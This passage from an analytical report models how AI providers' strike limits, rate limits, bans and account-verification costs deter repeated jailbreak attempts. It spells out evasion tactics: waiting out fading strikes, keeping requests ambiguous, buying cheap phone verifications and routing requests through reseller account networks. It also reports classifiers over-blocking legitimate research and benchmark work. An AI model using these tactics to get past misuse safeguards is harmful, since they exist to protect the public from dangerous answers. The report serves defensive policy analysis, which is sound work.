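| Strikes (k) | Attacker's cost per harmful answer | Lockouts among users with 0.05% false flags | Lockouts among users with 0.2% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,010 | 63% | 98% |
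| 2 | $4,510 | 26% | 91% |
| 3 | $3,010 | 8% | 76% |
| 5 | $1,810 | 0.4% | 37% |
| 10 | $910 | about 1 in 9 million | 0.8% |

As k rises, the attacker's cost falls in proportion to 1/k, while the risk to ordinary users falls much faster. Raising the limit from three strikes to five makes a harmful answer 40% cheaper but prevents about 95% of the lockouts at the 0.05% rate. The provider could restore the attacker's original cost by making accounts two-thirds more expensive to obtain, although honest users may have to pay part of the increase.

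The best threshold depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless lockout. Suppose that in one month attackers spend $100,000 and a million honest users send 2,000 requests each, of which 0.05% are wrongly flagged. Raising the limit from three strikes to five would increase harmful answers from about 33 to 55 and reduce lockouts of honest users from about 80,300 to 3,650. That is 22 more harmful answers and about 76,600 fewer lockouts, so the change is worthwhile if one harmful answer is less than about 3,500 times as bad as one lockout. Going from five strikes to ten would add about 55 more harmful answers and prevent nearly all the remaining lockouts, which would be worthwhile only if a harmful answer were less than about 67 times as bad as a lockout.

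A limit of ten strikes, or no limit, would then be reasonable for a rude joke, but even three strikes may be too many for serious help with a weapon. The calculation assumes that attackers spend the same amount whatever the threshold. Some would probably give up as the cost rises, which somewhat favours stricter limits.

If a five-strike rule locks 100 attackers' accounts in that month along with the 3,650 honest ones, fewer than 3% of the locked accounts belong to attackers. Herley and Schechter's warning about rare attacks applies here too, and it is a strong reason for a person to review an account before the provider closes it. Reviewing only the accounts that reach the threshold would mean fewer than 4,000 reviews a month, compared with about a million for reviewing every flag.

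### Fixed, fading and weighted strikes

If strikes never expire, nearly everyone is eventually locked out. At the 0.05% false-flag rate, a user who sends 2,000 requests a month collects an average of 12 false flags a year and has a 99% chance of reaching five. If the count restarts each month, the chance of a lockout during the year drops to about 4%. A provider that applies a permanent count to regular customers therefore needs a very low false-flag rate or a way to remove mistaken strikes.

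Fading strikes also help a patient attacker, who can stop at four flags on each account and wait for the next month. One harmful answer takes 1,000 attempts on average, which raise 900 flags. With twenty accounts, the attacker can make these attempts in a little over eleven months for a total of about $210 instead of $1,810. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often the provider patches the model in those months, since frequent patches may lower the attacker's p before they have made enough attempts. A monthly fee for each account would also make waiting more expensive.

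Weighting strikes by severity can, in theory, make lockouts rarer for honest users and attacks more expensive. Suppose an ambiguous flag counts as one point, a clear one as five, and the account locks at ten. An honest user whose flags are all ambiguous is locked out only at the tenth flag, so a lockout is as unlikely as with ten ordinary strikes. An attacker whose flags are all clear is locked out at the second and pays about $4,510 per harmful answer. But an attacker who keeps every request ambiguous gets ten flags and pays $910, half as much as under the five-strike rule. DALock's hit count has the same weakness when it underestimates a password's popularity. But that count never resets, even after a correct login, so an attacker can't wait for it to clear.

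Neither change is enough for the security researcher, whose forty flags a month exceed every one of these thresholds even at one point each. Some of the researcher's legitimate requests may also look as clear-cut as an attacker's. For such people, the provider has to lower the false-flag rate or apply a different rule.

Some services combine all of these features. Xbox (2023) introduced a system that gives players more strikes for more serious misconduct and removes each strike after six months. Two strikes bring a one-day suspension, four bring seven days, and eight bring a year without social features such as messaging and multiplayer games. Staff review each report before issuing a strike, and a successful appeal can remove it. A mistaken one-day suspension does little harm, so a service can impose one earlier than it would a ban.

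Xbox also reported that fewer than 1% of players received a temporary suspension in 2022, and that only a third of those received a second, which it took as a sign that people learn from the first. Those figures predate the strike system, so they can't show how well it works. A provider may also learn little from them about attackers, who already know that the provider forbids what they are doing and may continue on another account.

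### From an attacker's effort to an estimate of risk

The cost formula doesn't predict how many people would pay the cost, or how much harm they would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might estimate both. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer.

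The attackers in the case are novices with less than $30,000, who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer's safeguards include identity checks, classifiers, account bans and patches every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks from black markets when the price falls to what a novice might pay. The developer wants to argue that, with these measures, the expected harm from the model stays below a fixed limit.

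The developer first pays a red team, people who attack the safeguards on its behalf, to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. Each member's work produces a curve showing the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards. An answer scores between 0 (useless) and 1 (as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards). The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours it tested.

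Banning the testers would interrupt their work and make the results erratic. The developer therefore lets them continue, tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. The penalty corresponds to c_a in the cost formula, but is measured in hours instead of dollars. The developer has to rely on expert judgement for illegal methods that an attacker could use but the team is not allowed to try. This is a significant gap, because stolen or fraudulently opened accounts could be the cheapest ones available.

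The last step is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which turns these hours into an estimate of harm. For any one scenario, the expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ P(t) × f(t) dt

where a is the number of misuse attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, P(t) the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t, and f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest. The developer calculates the harm once with the protected model available and once with no model at all. The difference is the risk that the model adds.

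Safeguards enter by shifting P(t). Suppose an attacker would send an unprotected model 40 requests at two a day, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 40 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after 60. Bans could account for 25 of the extra days, for example if the attacker lost 100 accounts and needed two hours of an eight-hour day to replace each one. If 30% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 5% for 60, the safeguards stop five out of six of those who would otherwise have got that far. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

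Only some of the inputs come from measurements.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Misuse attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| Damage from a successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| Time attackers are willing to invest | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with an unprotected model | Expert estimate based on tests of the model's abilities |
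| Requests an attacker makes per day | Expert estimate based on the same tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurements, extended beyond the test |
| Time lost to each ban | Separate test, with expert judgement on illegal methods |

The final risk depends heavily on the expert estimates, and doubling either of the first two doubles it. Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose assumptions that overstate the risk. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, presents the model as one of several ways to make the argument.

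Time is a good measure of effort for attackers who have to think up new wordings. It works less well for resampling, because a program can resend a request for hours unattended. In that case, the money spent on accounts may limit attackers more than time does, so the dollar formula is a useful supplement.

In the case, the developer also keeps testing after release, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk approaches the limit. In a simulation with example numbers, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless, and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit. Responding within a month is soon enough there only because these attackers need a long time to do harm.

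### Harms that need one answer and harms that need many

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is difficult to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm. The cost formula shows the same problem. With the illustrative inputs, one account has about a 0.55% chance of producing a harmful answer before its fifth flag. If 1,000 people each try with a single account, there is a 99.6% chance that at least one of them succeeds, without anyone buying a second account. If one answer is enough to cause significant harm and the person who gets it can pass it on, even a strict limit on each account offers little protection, so the provider has to make p extremely small for such requests.

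A project that needs 50 separate answers is much easier to obstruct. At $1,810 each, the answers would cost about $90,500, three times what the novice in the safety case can spend. Without bans, they would cost $500. Bans are therefore most useful against long projects, provided every answer is about as hard to get as the first.

A reusable jailbreak removes that condition. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers made about 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's newer classifier system over 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. At the average pace, testers would make about 3,400 attempts in 30 hours. With the illustrative inputs, those attempts would cost about $6,200, mostly for some 600 accounts. If the jailbreak then worked 75% of the time, the next 50 answers would cost about $31 more.

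The provider's best response at that point is to patch the weakness, and a long project gives it time. In the safety case, the attacker can use only a few answers a day before turning to other work, while the developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. The attacker may therefore have to find a new jailbreak several times before finishing the project, and pay for the search each time. But an attacker who needed only one answer would have it before the first patch.

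## What AI providers enforce and which legitimate users it stops

The strike threshold in the cost model was invented because real ones are hard to find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish limits on how fast or how much customers can use their models. They mention thresholds in their enforcement rules, but don't state how many flags it takes to reach one. Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed, which gives a rough idea of how much bans harm honest users.

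### Rate limits in attempts per day

The table shows OpenAI's limits for GPT-6 Astra, from its *GPT-6 Astra* developer page, and Anthropic's shared limits for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, from its list of rate limits. Both companies also limit tokens, so the last column shows how many attempts are possible if each attempt uses 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

| Model and customer tier | Requests a minute | Requests a day | Attempts a day within the token limit |
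|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Build (lowest paid tier) | 5,000 | 7.2 million | 1.4 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 10,000 | 14.4 million | 5.8 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | 15,000 | 21.6 million | 21.6 million |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Start (lowest standard tier) | 4,000 | 5.8 million | 288,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Build | 10,000 | 14.4 million | 864,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Scale | 13,000 | 18.7 million | 2.3 million |

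The strictest limit in the table allows 2,994 attempts in 15 minutes. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, that gives a 95% chance of at least one success. Anthropic may start new customers on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. It raises those limits automatically as a customer builds up a history.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give preventing abuse as one reason for their limits. OpenAI's example of abuse is flooding the service. Anthropic aims to prevent abuse "while minimizing impact on common customer usage patterns". It also wants to share resources fairly and reduce accidental overspending. Google's other reasons are fair usage and system performance. None of the three mentions people who repeat a refused request, and a limit generous enough for ordinary business use will rarely stop such people.

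Spending limits are much tighter. Anthropic's Start tier has a cap of $500 a month, and a customer who reaches it has to wait for the next month or request a higher limit. OpenAI also sets a monthly usage limit for each organisation. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so an attempt of the size assumed above costs three cents, or less if the reply is a short refusal. At three cents each, a $500 cap like Anthropic's would allow about 16,700 attempts a month, or roughly 550 a day.

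At p = 0.1%, the $500 monthly limit still doesn't stop the attacker, because 2,994 attempts cost about $90. At p = 0.01%, the attacker needs about 30,000 attempts, which cost $900, and would have to continue into a second month or move to a higher tier. Lower prices allow more attempts within the limit. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists a newer top model at $8 and $40 per million tokens and an everyday model at $2 and $10. At those prices, $500 buys about 20,800 and 83,300 attempts respectively.

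Google shows customers their own request limits in an online console instead of publishing figures for each model. It does publish spending limits of $10, $50 or $200 in any ten minutes, depending on the tier, though these don't apply to every customer. If an attempt costs one cent, as in the cost model, an attacker on the $10 tier could make 1,000 attempts every ten minutes. The ten-minute limit alone would allow 144,000 attempts a day, but the attacker would reach the tier's overall cap of $250 after 25,000 attempts, in a little over four hours. Google says the ten-minute limits are meant to protect customers from unexpected charges, so any effect on attackers is incidental.

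### How OpenAI suspends access

OpenAI's main lockout rule applies to organisations whose requests to GPT-5 or later models repeatedly reach high risk levels. OpenAI first sends the organisation an error and a warning email, then cuts off its access to the model if the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days. OpenAI doesn't specify how many requests count as "repeatedly" and says the criteria may change.

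The notice period gives an honest company time to find out which of its users caused the warning, but it also gives an attacker time to keep trying. At p = 0.1%, an attacker who makes 18 attempts an hour for a week has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If those attempts still reach the model, OpenAI needs other ways to stop harmful answers during that week.

One is to delay the answer. OpenAI normally streams an answer while the model is still writing it, but for a user who may be violating its policies, it can hold the answer back and run more checks first. The user sees none of the answer unless it passes. This lowers p for that user without limiting the number of attempts. The penalty is mild, because an honest user whose answer passes loses only a little time.

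OpenAI can also block a single user through a safety identifier, a code that a developer can attach to each user's requests. It blocks an identifier from its models when it is highly confident of a violation, and currently applies such restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. As of June 2026, OpenAI could not unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block was permanent. The developer chooses the identifiers and could give a wrongly blocked person a new one, but OpenAI may then be unable to tell that person from an offender who has returned on a new account.

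OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, as of November 2026, sets separate rules for models that the company rates High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous abilities. GPT-5.6 Cyber is rated High and GPT-6 Cyber is rated Critical. OpenAI may suspend access to these models for seven days if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. A customer who needs access sooner can appeal to the support team. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating the system and that legitimate security research may sometimes trigger it.

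OpenAI applies different rules to API customers it has approved for zero data retention, which means it does not keep their requests and answers. For these customers, OpenAI also acts on individual requests and may return an error before the answer or partway through it, probably because it can't look later for a pattern in text it no longer has. These customers can still lose access after too many suspicious requests, so OpenAI must keep some count of flags even without the text. Appeals could be difficult because a reviewer can't reread a disputed request unless the customer saved a copy.

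### The equivalent rules at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic publishes less about the steps that lead to a ban. Its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that the company warns users whose prompts appear to violate its policy and may ban accounts for repeated violations, but it does not specify how long after a warning a ban can follow. The company also bans people for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as opening an account from a country it does not serve. To appeal, users must log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Anthropic has warned that replies are taking longer than usual.

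Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes four enforcement steps for the Gemini API. Google may first email the customer to understand what they are doing, then limit their usage, then suspend access temporarily. As a last resort, for serious violations, it may permanently close access to the Gemini API and other Google services. Automated systems look for violations, and staff may review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity. Customers can appeal against a suspension or closure.

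An honest customer who loses access to other Google services could lose ones they have relied on for years, but someone who opened an account only to attack the model would lose little besides that account. In the cost model, a harsher ban deters attackers only if it makes their next account more expensive, and losing these services may not do that.

Google keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to detect violations, so staff can look back at earlier attempts. Some customers are exempt, as with zero data retention at OpenAI. A 2025 version of Google Cloud's rules exempted customers who pay by invoice from this kind of logging on its Vertex AI service, and others could ask to opt out.

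Google has also suspended people for heavy use, with no suggestion that they intended harm. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports that customers lost access after connecting Google's coding tool and its Gemini services to outside agents such as OpenClaw. Some were paying up to $250 a month. They said they had stayed within their quotas and received no clear warning. Automated agents can send many similar requests quickly, so a limit based only on volume is likely to affect their users before it affects a patient attacker.

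### How one user can lock out an organisation

A password lockout can shut out an account's owner because of a stranger's guesses. Similarly, a company that builds a product on someone else's model may be held responsible for its customers' requests, because they all reach the provider through the company's account. If one customer keeps asking for help with a weapon, the flags may count against the company. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, a company may lose access altogether if it doesn't send safety identifiers, which distinguish its users. If it sends them, OpenAI may suspend only the person concerned, after a human review and warnings.

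Anyone who can use the product can raise flags, whether they want a harmful answer or to disrupt the company's service. The attacker doesn't need a user name, which they would need to lock someone out of a website.

Counting by organisation also makes it hard to choose a threshold. Suppose a company's product has 10,000 users who each send 20 harmless requests a day, and the provider wrongly flags 0.05% of those requests. The company gets about 100 false flags a day, or 700 a week. An attacker who makes 90 flagged attempts in that week raises the total to 790, which the provider could easily mistake for a busy week. A threshold that caught this attacker would also lock out the company in many ordinary weeks. If the provider counts by person, a typical user gets one false flag every 100 days and the attacker's 90 are obvious.

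Identifiers for each user therefore help both the company and the provider. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require them where individuals interact with a model. For visitors who haven't logged in, developers can send a session code instead. This is much weaker because a visitor may get a new code by starting another session. OpenAI also advises developers to require registration, and says asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further.

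Identifiers don't help if the provider acts against the whole organisation. Anthropic can put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity even when a member's own account is in good standing. Members see a notice when they log in and can request a review.

*Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a post on the technology forum Hacker News, describes one such lockout. According to the post, the banned company's administrators couldn't check its usage or billing because Anthropic had banned their email addresses too. Nobody at the company knew the cause, and the author wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or other farming topics had triggered the ban. Anthropic had not replied to messages sent through several channels. This is one side of a single case, and the ban may have had a good reason. But when a ban is unexplained, honest customers can't avoid repeating a mistake they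 can't identify.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of banned accounts on its Transparency Hub. In the newest update, Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times its total for the previous half-year. The first two rows of the table come from the February 2025 and August 2025 versions of the page.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
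|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic reversed only 0.37% of its bans in the latest period. This does not show that the remaining bans were correct, because the owners of about 96.5% of the banned accounts never appealed. Some surely knew they had broken the rules. Others may have found the form too much trouble, switched to a competitor or not realised they could appeal.

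If Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appealed ones, the number is about 1.2 million, but this is probably too high, since people are more likely to appeal when they have done nothing wrong. The 42,000 figure could also be too high or too low, because Anthropic may have restored some accounts out of leniency or rejected some justified appeals, and some of the decisions may concern bans from an earlier period.

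The share of successful appeals tripled between the last two periods. The number of reversals grew about 25-fold while the number of bans grew eightfold, so the growth in bans doesn't fully explain the growth in reversals. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more carefully.

The totals also combine bans for harmful use with bans for violating the terms of service or the rules on supported countries, and Anthropic does not break them down by reason. A spammer with 1,000 accounts could add 1,000 bans without ever receiving a refusal. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million bans stopped somebody who was repeating a harmful request.

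None of these records shows how much a strike threshold reduces successful attacks. To find out, a provider would have to let testers attack the service under different thresholds, replace each banned account at a realistic cost and compare how many harmful answers they obtained. The published rules show that thresholds exist, and the ban counts show that Anthropic closes accounts on a large scale. Neither shows how many attackers succeeded before a ban or returned afterwards.

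### How often providers block harmless requests

A ban usually begins with flags, so the rate of false flags matters as much as the threshold for a ban. Anthropic deliberately accepts a higher rate for its strongest public models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through, so the classifiers are more likely to catch dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

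The margin can also make a successful jailbreak less valuable, even if p stays the same. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier's boundary may reach only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

But these blocks also stop honest users. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, from potentially dangerous to clearly benign, and says its safety margin overlaps considerably with low-risk work that could serve either attack or defence. Anthropic says many of the actions it blocks are routine in professional security testing, IT Brief New Zealand reported. The company intends to restrict them until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users.

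The margin grew further in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, even though the technique had given access only to routine defensive work.

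Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an even broader block in biology, covering almost all queries, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a classifier blocks a request, the service passes it to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. In August, the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier otherwise behaves like the old one, roughly 85% of the earlier fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer.

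A change of that size would greatly reduce the number of legitimate users locked out by a strike rule. Suppose each fallback counted as a flag and medical students averaged ten a month before the update. By the cost model's formula, a five-strike limit would lock out 97% of them before the update and about 2% after it. It is unclear whether fallbacks actually count towards a ban. People who work in virology, toxicology or molecular design would see less improvement, because Fable 5 still sends their requests to the other model. Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

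There are few measurements of how often this happens. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions at launch ran without any fallback, but a session may contain many requests. If a session contains 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of a fallback, a 5% rate per session corresponds to about 0.26% per request. That is roughly five times the 0.05% that the cost model took from Cunningham and colleagues.

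The 0.05% rate is weak evidence about Fable 5 because the classifier ran in the background on traffic to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The rate also depends on how a provider sets up the classifier. For four versions, Cunningham and colleagues give rates between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic, well below the original system's 0.38%. They don't break the blocks down by user, but one finding suggests that scientists are blocked disproportionately often. A type of classifier that reads the model's internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The final system uses this type, which needs little compute, for its first check.

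### Legitimate work that resembles an attack

Some honest users receive more false flags than others and also resend requests, as an attacker would. They probably do this most often because they didn't like the first answer, but providers sometimes encourage it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users whose permitted request is blocked to try again with a narrower scope and less detail. An honest user who follows this advice sends a series of reworded, progressively milder requests on a sensitive subject, which may look much like an adaptive attacker's requests.

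Benchmark runs are another example. Researchers often ask a model thousands of difficult questions, sometimes several times each, and many concern chemistry or biology. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Fable 5's safeguards interfered with independent tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%. If blocked questions counted as wrong, the classifiers must have stopped about 40% of them.

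On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the article reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards diverted to it. The overall pass rate was 22.0%, which implies that the service diverted about 15% of the tasks. These are ordinary tests of ability, but if each diversion counted as a flag, a single run could get the tester's account banned.

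Safety research looks even more like an attack because its requests really are harmful. Feng and colleagues' test of their forecasts took 1.59 million attempts for each combination of attack, model and judge, more than most attackers could make. A provider that enforced a five-strike rule against such a study would almost immediately stop the kind of measurement that shows whether the limits work. Application developers face the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI advises them to test how their products hold up against people trying to break them, and those tests may get the developers' own accounts flagged.

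Penetration testers are perhaps the hardest legitimate users to recognise. Companies hire them to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. They look for vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and try again when it fails. A contract with the system's owner makes this legitimate, but the AI provider normally can't see it.

A provider can separate some of these cases by looking at how attempts are spread across requests, as well as the number of flags. A benchmark run usually covers many different questions with a few attempts at each, while a resampling attack concentrates on a few requests. Someone who regenerates an essay ten times raises no flags. But a safety study that measures ASR@N concentrates on harmful requests just as an attacker would, and a penetration tester may work on one vulnerability for days. To distinguish these users from attackers, the provider needs to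 know who is asking and why.

### Trusted access and protection for researchers

Trusted-access programmes try to supply that information in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber reviews applicants before giving them access to its cybersecurity models. Each approval covers a particular person or service only for a specified organisation, project, model and product. The most specialised models need a second approval, and GPT-6 Cyber customers must specify the network addresses they will connect from. OpenAI also has a special access programme for life-science research.

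Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a Cyber Verification Program among its help articles. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. That description doesn't include Fable, so a virologist who qualifies may still have to switch from Fable to another model.

Under the cost model, such programmes are attractive because they can lower the false-flag rate for the users it affects most. If approval cut the rate for the security researcher in the earlier example from 2% to 0.05%, they would expect one false flag a month instead of 40. An approved account is also harder to replace than an ordinary one, because an attacker who lost one would have to pass the review and any identity verification again. A provider can therefore set a higher strike threshold for approved customers without making attacks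 much easier.

An attacker could steal an approved account or deceive the reviewers. Each attempt would then be more likely to succeed than on an ordinary account, and fewer failures would raise a flag. OpenAI's narrow approvals limit the damage, but they also make the programme less convenient for consultants who move between clients. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules also describe no exemption from suspension for approved customers, so a tester with permission to use the model could presumably still reach the threshold and lose access for a week in the middle of a job.

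Programmes like these also depend on the provider's judgement of who deserves access. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, and a researcher who plans to criticise a company may be reluctant to ask it for permission. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues made this argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) and described company access programmes as an inadequate substitute for independent research. They proposed that AI companies commit to protecting people who test models in good faith from lawsuits (a legal safe harbour) and from losing their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

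For repeated attempts, the second commitment matters more. A promise not to sue helps researchers who fear a court case, but it doesn't restore an account that an automated system has closed halfway through an experiment. A bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, may not restore the account either. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5, but the announcement doesn't mention protection for accounts flagged during the search.

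A technical safe harbour is difficult to offer because an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. Exempting everyone who claims to do research would make the strike limit ineffective, but if the provider decides who acted in good faith only after closing the account, an honest researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting. Registering a study beforehand would avoid both problems. The researcher could tell the provider, or a university the provider trusts, which accounts they will use, which requests they will test and how many times they will attempt each one. The provider could then suspend its usual threshold for those accounts and still act on anything outside the plan.

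## Attackers with many accounts

An attacker with A accounts that the provider can't link to one another gets A × k attempts under a strike threshold of k, if every failure raises a flag. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then

1 − (1 − p)^(A × k)

| Accounts | Attempts at five strikes each | Chance of success if p = 0.1% | Chance of success if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
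| 10 | 50 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 500 | 39% | 5% |
| 600 | 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 20,000 | 100,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Lowering the strike limit doesn't help much. At p = 0.1%, a five-strike limit keeps an attacker's chance of success to about 5% only if they have no more than ten accounts. A one-strike limit raises that to 51 accounts, but in the cost model it also locked out 63% of honest users. With 20,000 accounts and p = 0.01%, an attacker who makes one attempt from each account has an 86% chance of success, and no account gets more than one strike.

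Linking accounts is more effective. If the provider can sort an attacker's accounts into groups of ten and count strikes by group, the attacker gets a tenth of the attempts. Honest users notice no difference as long as the links are correct. If the provider can't link accounts, the limit holds attackers back only to the extent that new identities are expensive.

### The 24,000 accounts that copied Claude

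In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). This gives some idea of how many accounts a well-funded group can obtain. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, but use varied widely. Moonshot had only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so its average must have been in the thousands.

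The three companies were trying to copy Claude's abilities, not to get past its refusals. They wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and mostly asked about coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Such requests rarely look harmful individually. The case therefore can't show how long an account would last if it kept sending requests that Claude refuses.

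Attackers can obtain accounts in large numbers. Under a five-strike limit, an attacker with 24,000 accounts could make 120,000 flagged attempts. To hold the chance of even one harmful answer to 5%, the provider would need to keep each attempt's chance of success below about one in 2.3 million.

According to Anthropic, the companies got access through commercial proxy services, which resell Claude and other models through networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. An attacker who buys from such a service doesn't have to open any accounts, and the flags raised by their requests may be spread across accounts shared with other customers.

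These services also have many ordinary customers, because Anthropic offers no commercial access in China. Commsrisk's *AI Needs RA More than RA Needs AI*, a commentary on research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes resellers known as "transfer stations" that offer Claude at about a tenth of the official price. At such prices, a reseller may not want a customer who uses up an account every five requests, and might drop resampling attackers for commercial reasons, but nobody seems to have tested this.

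Anthropic eventually linked the accounts. Some shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests or were active at coordinated times, and technical data about the requests pointed to particular employees. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but that campaign involved 13 million exchanges. A resampling attack with 3,000 attempts would be less than a four-thousandth of that size and would leave far less evidence.

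Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. The trusted-access programmes described earlier face a similar risk, because easier terms for researchers also attract people posing as researchers.

### What another account costs

Many websites try to limit fake accounts by sending a code to a phone number. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell the use of a number to receive the code. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for the year to July 2025. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), introduced an index that tracks daily prices in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

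| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification | Price of 600 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $2,958 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,944 |
| United States | $0.26 | $156 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $60 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $48 |

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker facing a five-strike limit would have to spend between $48 and about $3,000 on phone numbers for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The cost model assumed $10 per account. At $0.26 per account, its estimated cost for one harmful answer drops from $1,810 to about $57.

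The real price per verified account is probably higher, because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor, but over 90% did with another. At the 21% rate, a buyer who has to pay for failures would spend about $1.24 per verified American account. The averages also cover all kinds of platforms, and verifying an account could cost more on an AI service that screens numbers carefully.

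An AI provider has limited control over these prices. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. A vendor can also use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms, so it can recover the card's cost elsewhere and sell the AI verification cheaply. A provider could refuse numbers from countries where verification is cheap, but those countries include the United States and the United Kingdom, where many of its honest customers live.

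Providers don't always require a phone check. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that users no longer need one to open an account or use ChatGPT, only to create a first API key. One number can be used for that purpose on up to three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*, which may further reduce the cost per account. Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* says that new Claude users must verify a number when they create an account.

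For API customers, prepayment may be the bigger obstacle. OpenAI's lowest paid tier requires $5 of credit, so 600 accounts would require $3,000. An attacker banned from each account after five short requests would have spent almost none of that credit, and would lose the rest unless OpenAI refunded it. Prepayment therefore makes bans more expensive for attackers at little cost to honest customers, who use the credit they buy. It doesn't affect attackers who use free accounts.

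### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

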